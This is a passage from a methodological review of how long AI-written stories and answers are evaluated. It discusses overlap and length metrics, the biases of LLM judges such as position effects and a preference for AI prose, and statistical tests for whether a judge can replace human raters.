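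The correlation that Tutone and colleagues use measures only how steadily ratings rise or fall with a metric, so some useful metrics may do poorly on it. For example, they expect a good story to have a middling SBERT-Div, since a story is repetitive if its sentences are all alike and doesn't hold together if they have nothing in common. If readers did rate the stories in the middle highest, the correlation could be close to zero even if the metric identified those stories perfectly. A graph of the ratings against the metric would show this pattern.

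The .29 correlation for CR-POS may be due almost entirely to length. Longer stories tend to compress better and have more room for detail, and the published figure isn't adjusted for length.

The results are good evidence that none of the seven metrics could have replaced these readers, but weaker evidence of how well the metrics would match the ratings of a larger panel reading the same language.

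### Long answers with a reference

Overlap metrics should work better on answers to factual questions than on stories, because an expert can say what a good answer contains. Fan, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave these metrics a fair test in *LFQA-E*. They collected 1,618 questions in English and Chinese, each with an expert-checked reference answer, and 7,323 pairs of competing answers. Two raters judged which answer in each pair covered more of the reference, and could call a tie. Their agreement was substantial, with a kappa of about .65.

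| Method | Agreement with the raters' verdicts |
|---|---|
| Three further raters with doctorates | 79.9% |
| Best of 17 automatic methods (the language model o1-mini) | 60.9% |
| BERTScore, which compares meaning with the reference | 53.3% |
| ROUGE-1 | 52.6% |
| Choosing the longer answer | 47.7% |

The figures average the English and Chinese results. None of the 17 methods came close to the human level. The language models among them are now old, but the ROUGE formula has not changed. Even when calculated against the same reference that the raters used, ROUGE got barely half of the verdicts right.

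Ties explain part of ROUGE's disagreement with raters. Fan and colleagues compared ROUGE scores to three decimal places, so two answers almost never tied, and ROUGE missed nearly all the pairs that raters considered equal. Fan and colleagues also deliberately chose answers of similar quality, such as forum posts with nearly the same number of votes. ROUGE would probably be better at distinguishing a good answer from a very bad one.

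Xu and colleagues found much the same in 2023, with 12 metrics and experts from seven fields. Choosing the longer answer matched the experts' preference 68% of the time and ROUGE matched it 58% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 80% of the time. In other data, choosing the longer answer matched only 38% of judgments on coherence. Perplexity was just as unstable. The same rule for choosing answers by perplexity matched 60% of the experts' preferences but only 21% of the coherence judgments in another collection, where the opposite rule would have worked far better. A metric whose direction depends on the dataset can't be used on a new dataset without asking readers first.

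### Repetitive stories that readers preferred

Huot, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) show in *Agents' Room* that a plausible metric can match readers' ranking in one comparison and reverse it in the next. They had several specialised copies of a model each write one part of a story, then compared the results with stories generated from a single prompt and with human stories. Raters with a background in writing or literature made 9,900 pairwise judgments.

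| Stories | Words | Different words | Repeated trigrams | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,439 | 50% | 16% | (reference) |
| Model, single prompt | 1,207 | 45% | 29% | 20.7 |
| Specialised writers, fine-tuned | 3,129 | 36% | 46% | 17.5 |

The raters ranked the human stories first, those from the specialised writers second and those from the single prompt last. Measures of repetition and vocabulary also rank the human stories first, but they reverse the order of the two machine systems. ROUGE-L reverses that order too. Length explains some of the reversal, since a 3,000-word story has more room for repetition than a 1,200-word one. Comparing the first 1,000 words of each story would be fairer. The longer story won only about 51% of comparisons, so readers were not just choosing by length.

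Combining many features may work better than using one. *Towards a Linguistic Evaluation of Narratives* (Maisto, 2026) measured 33 features, from verb tenses to connectives such as "because", in 23 novels. It then gave a HANNA story a high score if the story's profile resembled award-winning novels more than self-published romances and critically panned bestsellers. The scores had a Kendall correlation of .345 with the human ratings, compared with .18 for ROUGE-1 and .25 for the best language model in an earlier study of the same stories.

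This is the best argument that surface features contain more information than single metrics suggest. But Maisto chose the weights, dropped four features and selected one of eight formulas to get the best match with those same ratings. The eight formulas gave correlations from .08 to .35. The test also included HANNA's human stories, which are longer and much better than the rest, so much of the correlation may come from separating those stories from the others. Testing the formula with fixed weights on new stories by current models would show how much of the .345 correlation holds beyond this dataset.

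Style can mislead badly. A program that grouped the novels by their features put *The Remains of the Day*, which won the Booker Prize, with two self-published romances. Maisto thinks the first-person narrator and frequent present tense probably caused this.

### What a program can rule out

Simple counts are at their best when a text has failed outright. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, gave models the same request five times and measured how the lengths varied. They report the coefficient of variation of the lengths (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean) and also how close the mean came to the target:

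length accuracy = 100 × (1 − |mean length − target| / target), with 0 as the minimum

Both are necessary. Two texts of 500 and 3,500 words average 2,000, which gives a perfect length accuracy for a 2,000-word request, and only the variation of 75% exposes the problem. The opposite mistake is what He and colleagues call "pseudo-stability", when a model is consistent only because it always stops far too early. These are some of their results for a story of 100 chapters, with a target of about 20,000 words:

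| Model | Mean words | Length variation | Length accuracy | Mean chapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 1.9% | 0.9% | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 33.9% | 4.8% | 7 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 45.4% | 31.6% | 45 |

An LLM judge gave the 176-word stories 88.7% for quality, a score that did not reflect the failure evident from their word count. These models date from 2024, and current ones may write far more, but the same kinds of failure are still worth checking for. Some texts ended after 10 of 40 sections with a friendly remark to the user, others jumped from an early chapter to the last one, and some got stuck in a loop.

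Repeating the same passage can help a text reach its target length, so a length check needs a repetition check beside it. Fifty copies of a twelve-word sentence have a trigram repetition rate of 98%, far above the 46% rate for the stories that raters liked in the study by Huot and colleagues. A rate of 46% is a reason to check the text, but it doesn't justify rejecting it.

Checks also lose their value when developers build a system to pass them. He and colleagues later designed a method that raises the probability of the next chapter heading once a chapter is long enough and prevents the model from stopping before the last chapter. Its outputs averaged 15,651 words. A complete set of headings from such a system shows only that the method works, and readers still have to judge whether the chapters contain a story.

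A program can establish that a text is much too short, lacks a required section or repeats the same passage for pages. A search for long matching sequences can also find copied passages, even if the Creativity Index, which is based on such a search, is a poor guide to creativity. A low ROUGE score, an unusual perplexity or a small vocabulary is not a reason to reject a text, since readers may prefer it. Passing every check shows only that a text is worth giving to a reader.

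It makes sense to run these checks before paying raters, but the results must include the failures. If 20 of a system's 100 reports break off halfway and the researcher replaces them without saying so, the ratings will make the system look better than it is.

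## Language models as judges of long writing

A text that passes every automatic check still has to be read, and researchers now often use a second language model to do this. This model, called an LLM judge, follows instructions to score a single text or chooses between two. It can read a whole novel in minutes, which no human panel can do. Whether its scores can replace a panel's depends on what the researcher wants to find out.

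### From prompt to score

Tutone and colleagues published the full prompt for the judge that scored their 200 short stories. It contains an instruction to act as an objective evaluator, followed by one criterion and a brief definition. For surprise, the definition is whether the story takes an unexpected turn or breaks common expectations. The rest of the prompt contains the scale, the story and the required form of the answer: a whole number from 1 to 5, a reason of at most 30 words and a short excerpt as evidence.

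The model scores each criterion in a separate run, without access to its other scores. When it scored all eleven criteria at once in an earlier trial, the scores rose and fell together too closely, which suggested a halo effect. Human raters can't separate the criteria this way, because they still remember a story's clumsy sentences when they score its plot.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a score of 4 one time and 5 the next. Tutone and colleagues kept this randomness low and ran everything three times. The study *LLM Review* also averaged three runs. Averaging reduces random variation but does not remove an error that recurs in every run.

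A badly worded scale makes scores hard to interpret, whether the judge is a model or a person. In *LLM Review*, a 0 could mean either suspected plagiarism or extremely poor writing, so readers can't tell from the score which fault the judge found.

When the judge has to choose between two texts, the prompt contains both and the model answers A or B, sometimes with the option of a tie. The order can affect the answer, so researchers run the prompt again with the texts swapped and average the results. If a judge picks the town council's own briefing 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%, a slight preference, and position shifts the rate by 15 points in either direction. If researchers run each order only once, they can count the result as a tie when the judge picks a different text after the swap.

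Language-model judges often change their verdict when the same two texts are presented in the opposite order. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* compared stories written from full and staged instructions, using a model that judged 30 pairs in both orders. Its verdict on overall quality stayed the same in 83% of pairs, and its verdict on instruction adherence in 77%. A prompt that made the model record its judgments on individual points before choosing did not make the verdicts more stable (80% and 70%).

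In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) mention that language model judges are also known to favour longer answers and their own output. Swapping the order of the answers does not correct either bias.

### Perfect scores for AI stories

The readers recruited by Tutone and colleagues scored human and AI stories much alike. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, did not:

| Criterion | Readers, human stories | Readers, AI stories | Judge, human stories | Judge, AI stories |
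|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Overall creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

The judge scored the AI stories significantly higher on all eleven criteria, while the readers did so on only two. On six criteria (the three with 5.00 in the table, plus effectiveness, elaboration and value), the judge gave every AI story full marks, so those scores can't distinguish between the five models that wrote them.

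Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model, so it looks more like a preference for AI prose in general. Predictability may be part of the reason. The less predictable a story was to the judge's own model, the lower the judge tended to score it on every criterion, even originality and novelty. A similar pattern appeared among the human stories alone, so the judge's preference for AI stories doesn't fully explain it.

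The prompt may also have contributed. Readers used a scale from "poor" to "excellent", while the judge's instructions defined a 5 as "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence for the aspect". A story can contain clear evidence of originality without its originality being excellent. The many scores at the top also make the size of the bias hard to estimate. On overall creativity, the judge scored the AI stories 0.10 points higher than the human stories and the readers scored them 0.11 points higher, but the judge gave the human stories 4.90, which left almost no room for a larger gap.

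Among the human stories, where the judge's scores varied more, they agreed only weakly with the readers' scores. Kendall's tau was highest for elaboration, at .31, and was .23 for overall creativity and .01 for surprise. The agreement was weak partly because each story had only about two readers. With so few readers and a single-reader reliability of .20, even a perfect judge could reach a correlation of only about .60. A tau of .31 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about .47 if scores follow a bell curve, which is only roughly true here. The judge may therefore have done reasonably well on elaboration. The result for surprise would remain near zero after any plausible correction.

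The judge's creativity scores also seem to have measured something different from readers' scores. They were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise, whereas readers' scores were related to novelty, originality and surprise.

Tutone and colleagues tested only one judge, the 2024 model Llama 3.3. Newer judges may do better, but these results can't show whether they have the same bias.

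### How close a judge can come to three raters

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for evaluating creative writing, also found substantial disagreement between automatic and human judgments, according to the staged-instruction study. That study's own judges, which were newer models, mainly Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, did better than this finding might suggest. Three people had scored 100 of the same stories.

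We should interpret the correlations relative to the maximum that the raters' reliability allows. For structure, the panel's alpha of .201 implies a reliability of about .43 for the mean of three raters, so the highest possible correlation is about √.43 = .66.

| Criterion | Panel's alpha | Reliability of the panel mean | Ceiling | Judges' correlation with the panel mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure and coherence | .201 | .43 | .66 | .633 |
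| Craft | .232 | .48 | .69 | .624 |
| Genre effectiveness | .213 | .45 | .67 | .497 |
| Characterisation | .077 | .20 | .45 | .506 |
| Originality | .036 | .10 | .32 | .437 |

On structure, the judges came close to the ceiling. On originality and characterisation they went above it, which shouldn't be possible.

Alpha is the wrong statistic for this calculation because it counts differences in severity between raters as disagreement. The same three people scored all the stories, so a harsh rater lowers every panel mean equally and doesn't change the order of the stories. The correlations in the last column are rank correlations, which depend only on that order.

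A consistency ICC would give a better ceiling, but the study doesn't report one. It wouldn't have to be high to allow a correlation of .437, which requires the panel mean to have a reliability of at least .437² = .19. A single-rater consistency of about .07 is enough for that. Chance may also have contributed to the result, since the 95% interval for the originality correlation runs from .27 to .58.

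The same correction makes the result for structure less impressive. If single-rater consistency were .30, for example, the ceiling would be .75, and .633 would be further below it.

Two other things may have inflated the .633. The stories came from six models of very unequal skill, so a judge could reach a fair correlation just by recognising the weakest model's work. The people and the judges also had the same checklist of requirements. Both may have given lower structure scores to stories that missed a requirement, which would look like agreement about structure.

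A separate test with 30 other pairs removed the differences between models. Both stories in a pair came from the same model and the same request, one with full and one with staged instructions. One person judged each pair, and so did an LLM judge:

| Question | Same preference | Weighted kappa (squared weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Which story follows the instructions better? | 63% | .544 |
| Which is the better piece of creative writing? | 40% | .078 |

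Agreement was moderate on instructions, perhaps because the checklist specifies what to look for. It was hardly better than chance on overall quality, but with 30 pairs, the 40% has a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%. Each pair also had only one rater, so it is unknown how often a second person would have agreed with the first, though the panel's low alphas suggest not often.

The judge gave the same verdict on quality for 83% of these pairs when the order of the two texts was swapped, but its verdict matched a person's for only 40%.

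### Judging stories of 40,000 words

These stories were all short, but *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) tested a judge on much longer ones. The paper presents NarraWorld, a memory system that records a story's events and what each character knows about them while a model writes. NarraWorld and two other methods each continued five openings for 14 chapters and at least 40,000 words, producing 15 stories. Two people with a background in narrative analysis read each complete story, without knowing which method had produced it, and scored it on five criteria from 0 to 100. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 16 narrower criteria, which the researchers combined into the same five.

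| Criterion | Rank correlation of judge and readers | Average gap between judge and readers | Average gap between the two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | .68 | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| World and coherence | .61 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Character | .52 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Plot | .48 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| Style and creativity | .38 | 7.6 | 9.0 |
| Overall | .55 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

The judge did worst on style, where the readers also differed most from each other. The judge may seem closer to the readers than they are to each other partly because its gap is presumably measured from the average of two readers' scores, which contains less noise than either score alone.

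With 15 stories, the 95% interval for the overall correlation of .55 runs from about .05 to .83, and the interval for the style correlation includes zero. The judge and the readers ranked the three methods in the same order, with NarraWorld first, but two random rankings of three methods match one time in six. The judge's averages cover three runs of each method, while the readers saw only a sample of five stories per method.

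The judge scored each chapter separately, then gave a final score based on the opening and a running summary. It never received a whole story at once, so if chapter 12 contradicted chapter 3 on a detail missing from the summary, it could not detect the contradiction. The coherence scores therefore reflect single chapters more than the whole story.

The team checked separately for contradictions in 36 stories of roughly 10,000 words. Two readers and an LLM judge marked which of 19 kinds of consistency error each story contained. One reader marked 12 errors and the other 13, but they agreed on seven. A coordinator who didn't know the judge's results then reviewed the disagreements, and the final list contained five errors. The LLM judge marked eight, including four of those five.

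By this standard the judge was at least as accurate as either reader, since neither reader can have been right about more than five of their 12 or 13 marks. Some of the judge's four rejected marks may even be real contradictions that both people missed. These counts are very small, but finding contradictions between distant pages is a promising use for a model, because it is the task raters do worst when they are tired or read only sampled passages.

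### Ranking systems instead of stories

Researchers mostly want to know which system writes better, and a judge that is unreliable about single stories can still be useful for that. Suppose that within each system, the stories' true quality has a standard deviation of 1 and the judge's scores correlate with it at .5. The judge's noise then has a standard deviation of about 1.73. If system A's stories are half a point better on average than system B's, the judge will score a random story by A above a random story by B only 57% of the time. But if it scores 100 stories by each system, A's average will be higher 96% of the time.

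Now suppose the judge also adds one point to B's score because of its style. It will put B first 96% of the time, and scoring 1,000 stories would only make the wrong ranking more certain, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

A judge is therefore safest to use when the systems write in similar styles, such as two versions of a model or one model instructed in two ways. The staged-instruction study made this kind of comparison, and both the judges and the panel rated structure clearly higher with full instructions. Comparing AI writing with human writing is the riskiest use, given the full marks in the study by Tutone and colleagues.

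A language model may also favor its own stories when it acts as a judge. In *LLM Review*, GPT-4o judged stories by five models, including itself, and gave its own the highest average on all five criteria. The researchers suspected self-preference, because those stories did not rank as the most novel on automatic measures. But the other four models were far smaller, with at most about 3 billion parameters, so GPT-4o's stories may have been better.

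Human ratings can correct some of the bias. Unell and colleagues describe a family of methods in which people score a small random sample and the researcher uses it to adjust the automatic scores. In its simplest form, for a system's average, this is

corrected average = judge's average for all texts + (people's average − judge's average, both for the sample)

If the judge gives a system's 1,000 reports an average score of 4.2, people can rate a sample of 100 of them to correct that average. If the sample averages 4.3 from the judge and 3.8 from people, the corrected average for the system is 4.2 + (3.8 − 4.3) = 3.7. Each system needs its own sample, because the judge's scores may be biased towards one system's style.

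### Comparing the judge with the panel mean

Before relying on a judge, researchers usually have people score some of the same texts. For *LLM Review*, nine students used the judge's rubric to rate science fiction stories of about 300 words on a scale from 0 to 5. The team compared the judge's score for each story with the students' mean score. The ICC for absolute agreement was between .58 and .65, depending on the criterion.

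The team also used a Bland-Altman analysis, which describes the disagreement in points. It subtracts the panel mean from the judge's score for every story. The average of these differences is the bias, and the limits of agreement are

limits = bias ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the differences

For the use of scientific concepts, the bias was 0.016 points, and about 95% of the differences should fall between the limits of −0.32 and 0.35. The judge would then nearly always be within about a third of a point of nine people, which sounds excellent.

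But the stories hardly differed in quality, with a standard deviation of only 0.23 in their panel means. A useless judge that gave every story the average score of 3.98 would have no bias, and its limits of agreement would be about ±0.45. The real judge's limits were only about a quarter narrower. The useless judge's ICC would be 0, so it makes sense to report the ICC alongside the limits of agreement.

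Both checks need enough people scoring the same texts as the judge, on the same scale, to give a reliable mean. Nine raters should usually be enough, although the study doesn't report how far they agreed. A bigger weakness is that people rated stories from only one system, while the study used the judge to compare five. The check therefore can't show whether the judge's scores were biased toward some of the five systems.

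### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

An ICC of .6 with the panel mean is also hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would have done. If a tenth student had reached only .5, a judge with .6 would be a good replacement. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, build this comparison into a statistical test:

1. At least three people and the judge score the same 50 to 100 texts.
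2. The researcher sets one rater aside and checks, for each text, whether the judge or that rater is closer to the remaining raters.
3. The researcher calculates the share of texts on which the judge is at least as close as the rater, and the share on which the rater is at least as close as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. A significance test shows whether the judge's share is larger than the rater's share minus an allowance.
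5. The researcher repeats this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

Story A in the small coherence panel got a 4, a 5 and a 3 from raters 1, 2 and 3. If the judge gives it a 4 and rater 3 is set aside, the judge wins, because its 4 is closer than rater 3's 3 to the remaining scores of 4 and 5. If rater 1 is set aside instead, the result is a tie, because rater 1 also gave a 4.

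The allowance is there because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues use .1 for crowdworkers, .15 for skilled raters and .2 for experts. A judge can therefore pass even if it does somewhat worse than the people it replaces. For example, if the judge is at least as close on 65% of texts and an expert is on 75%, the judge still beats the expert's share minus the .2 allowance, which is 55%. Experts get the largest allowance because they cost the most, but a team that hired experts because mistakes would be serious may want a smaller one.

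The test also favours judges whose scores stay close to the average. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for numeric ratings, the ideal judge gives each text the mean of the panel's scores. If most texts get similar scores, a judge can do well by giving nearly all of them the usual score. On the SummEval news summaries, Mistral's scores correlated at only .12 with people's, but 62% of the time they were at least as close to the panel's as a randomly chosen rater's were. GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of .54 but were that close only 48% of the time. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to the uneven spread of the scores. Researchers should therefore report a correlation or an ICC next to the test result.

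Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024 on ten datasets, none of which contained stories. On nine of the ten, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompt. On SummEval, no model passed until the prompt included four texts with human scores.

### When raters read different texts

The original test needs the same people to score every text, and few people will read 100 long reports. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It needs at least three human scores per text, but different people can score different texts.

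A program draws a random sample of texts, with replacement, and three human scores for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha, replaces one of the three scores for every text with the judge's, and calculates alpha again. It repeats the process several hundred times. The judge passes if it increases disagreement by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if the human alpha is .40, disagreement is .60, so alpha may fall by at most .06, to .34.

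Omar and colleagues recommend about 100 texts and a human alpha of at least .2. The second requirement is hard to meet with ratings of fiction. Because the margin grows with human disagreement, a judge that answers at random can pass when the human raters hardly agree. In simulations, this started to happen when alpha fell below .1. In the staged-instruction study, structure barely met the requirement, with an alpha of .201. Alpha was only .036 for originality and .077 for characterisation, so passing the test on either would mean nothing.

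The tests covered 18 models and 20 collections of texts, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, models passed in 35% of 201 combinations of model and collection. With the best of several prompts for each combination, they passed in 47%, though picking a prompt after seeing the results makes a judge look better than it is. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 collections with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. No model passed on every collection, so a judge's success with one kind of text does not justify trusting it with another.

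A judge that passes the test agrees with the panel as a whole, but may still disagree with a minority of its raters. In the simulations, judges that shared the taste of the larger of two groups passed easily. If 20 general readers and three trained writers rated the same stories, a judge could pass even if it never agreed with the writers. For such cases, Omar and colleagues suggest testing the judge separately against each group, which requires at least three scores per text from every group.

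### Choosing the texts that people read

Even a small check of a judge against human raters takes many hours when the texts are long. Three people need 40 hours to read 100 briefings of 2,000 words, and would need 1,100 hours to read 100 stories of 55,000 words. Metric Match, a method proposed by Unell and colleagues, reduces the number of texts people have to score to estimate a judge's correlation or ICC with human raters.

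Other language models first score all the texts, which costs little, and the researcher calculates how well the judge agrees with them. A program then draws 20 random subsets, each as large as the budget allows, and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to their agreement on the full collection. People score only that subset. Across 15 datasets, including the HANNA stories, the estimates had 18.7% less error on average than estimates from randomly chosen texts. Researchers needed about a third fewer human ratings to reach the same accuracy.

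The method assumes that if a subset is representative of the judge's agreement with other models, it is also representative of the judge's agreement with people. If the judge and the other models share a bias toward AI prose, their scores can agree closely on texts that readers would object to, and the subset may contain too few of those texts.
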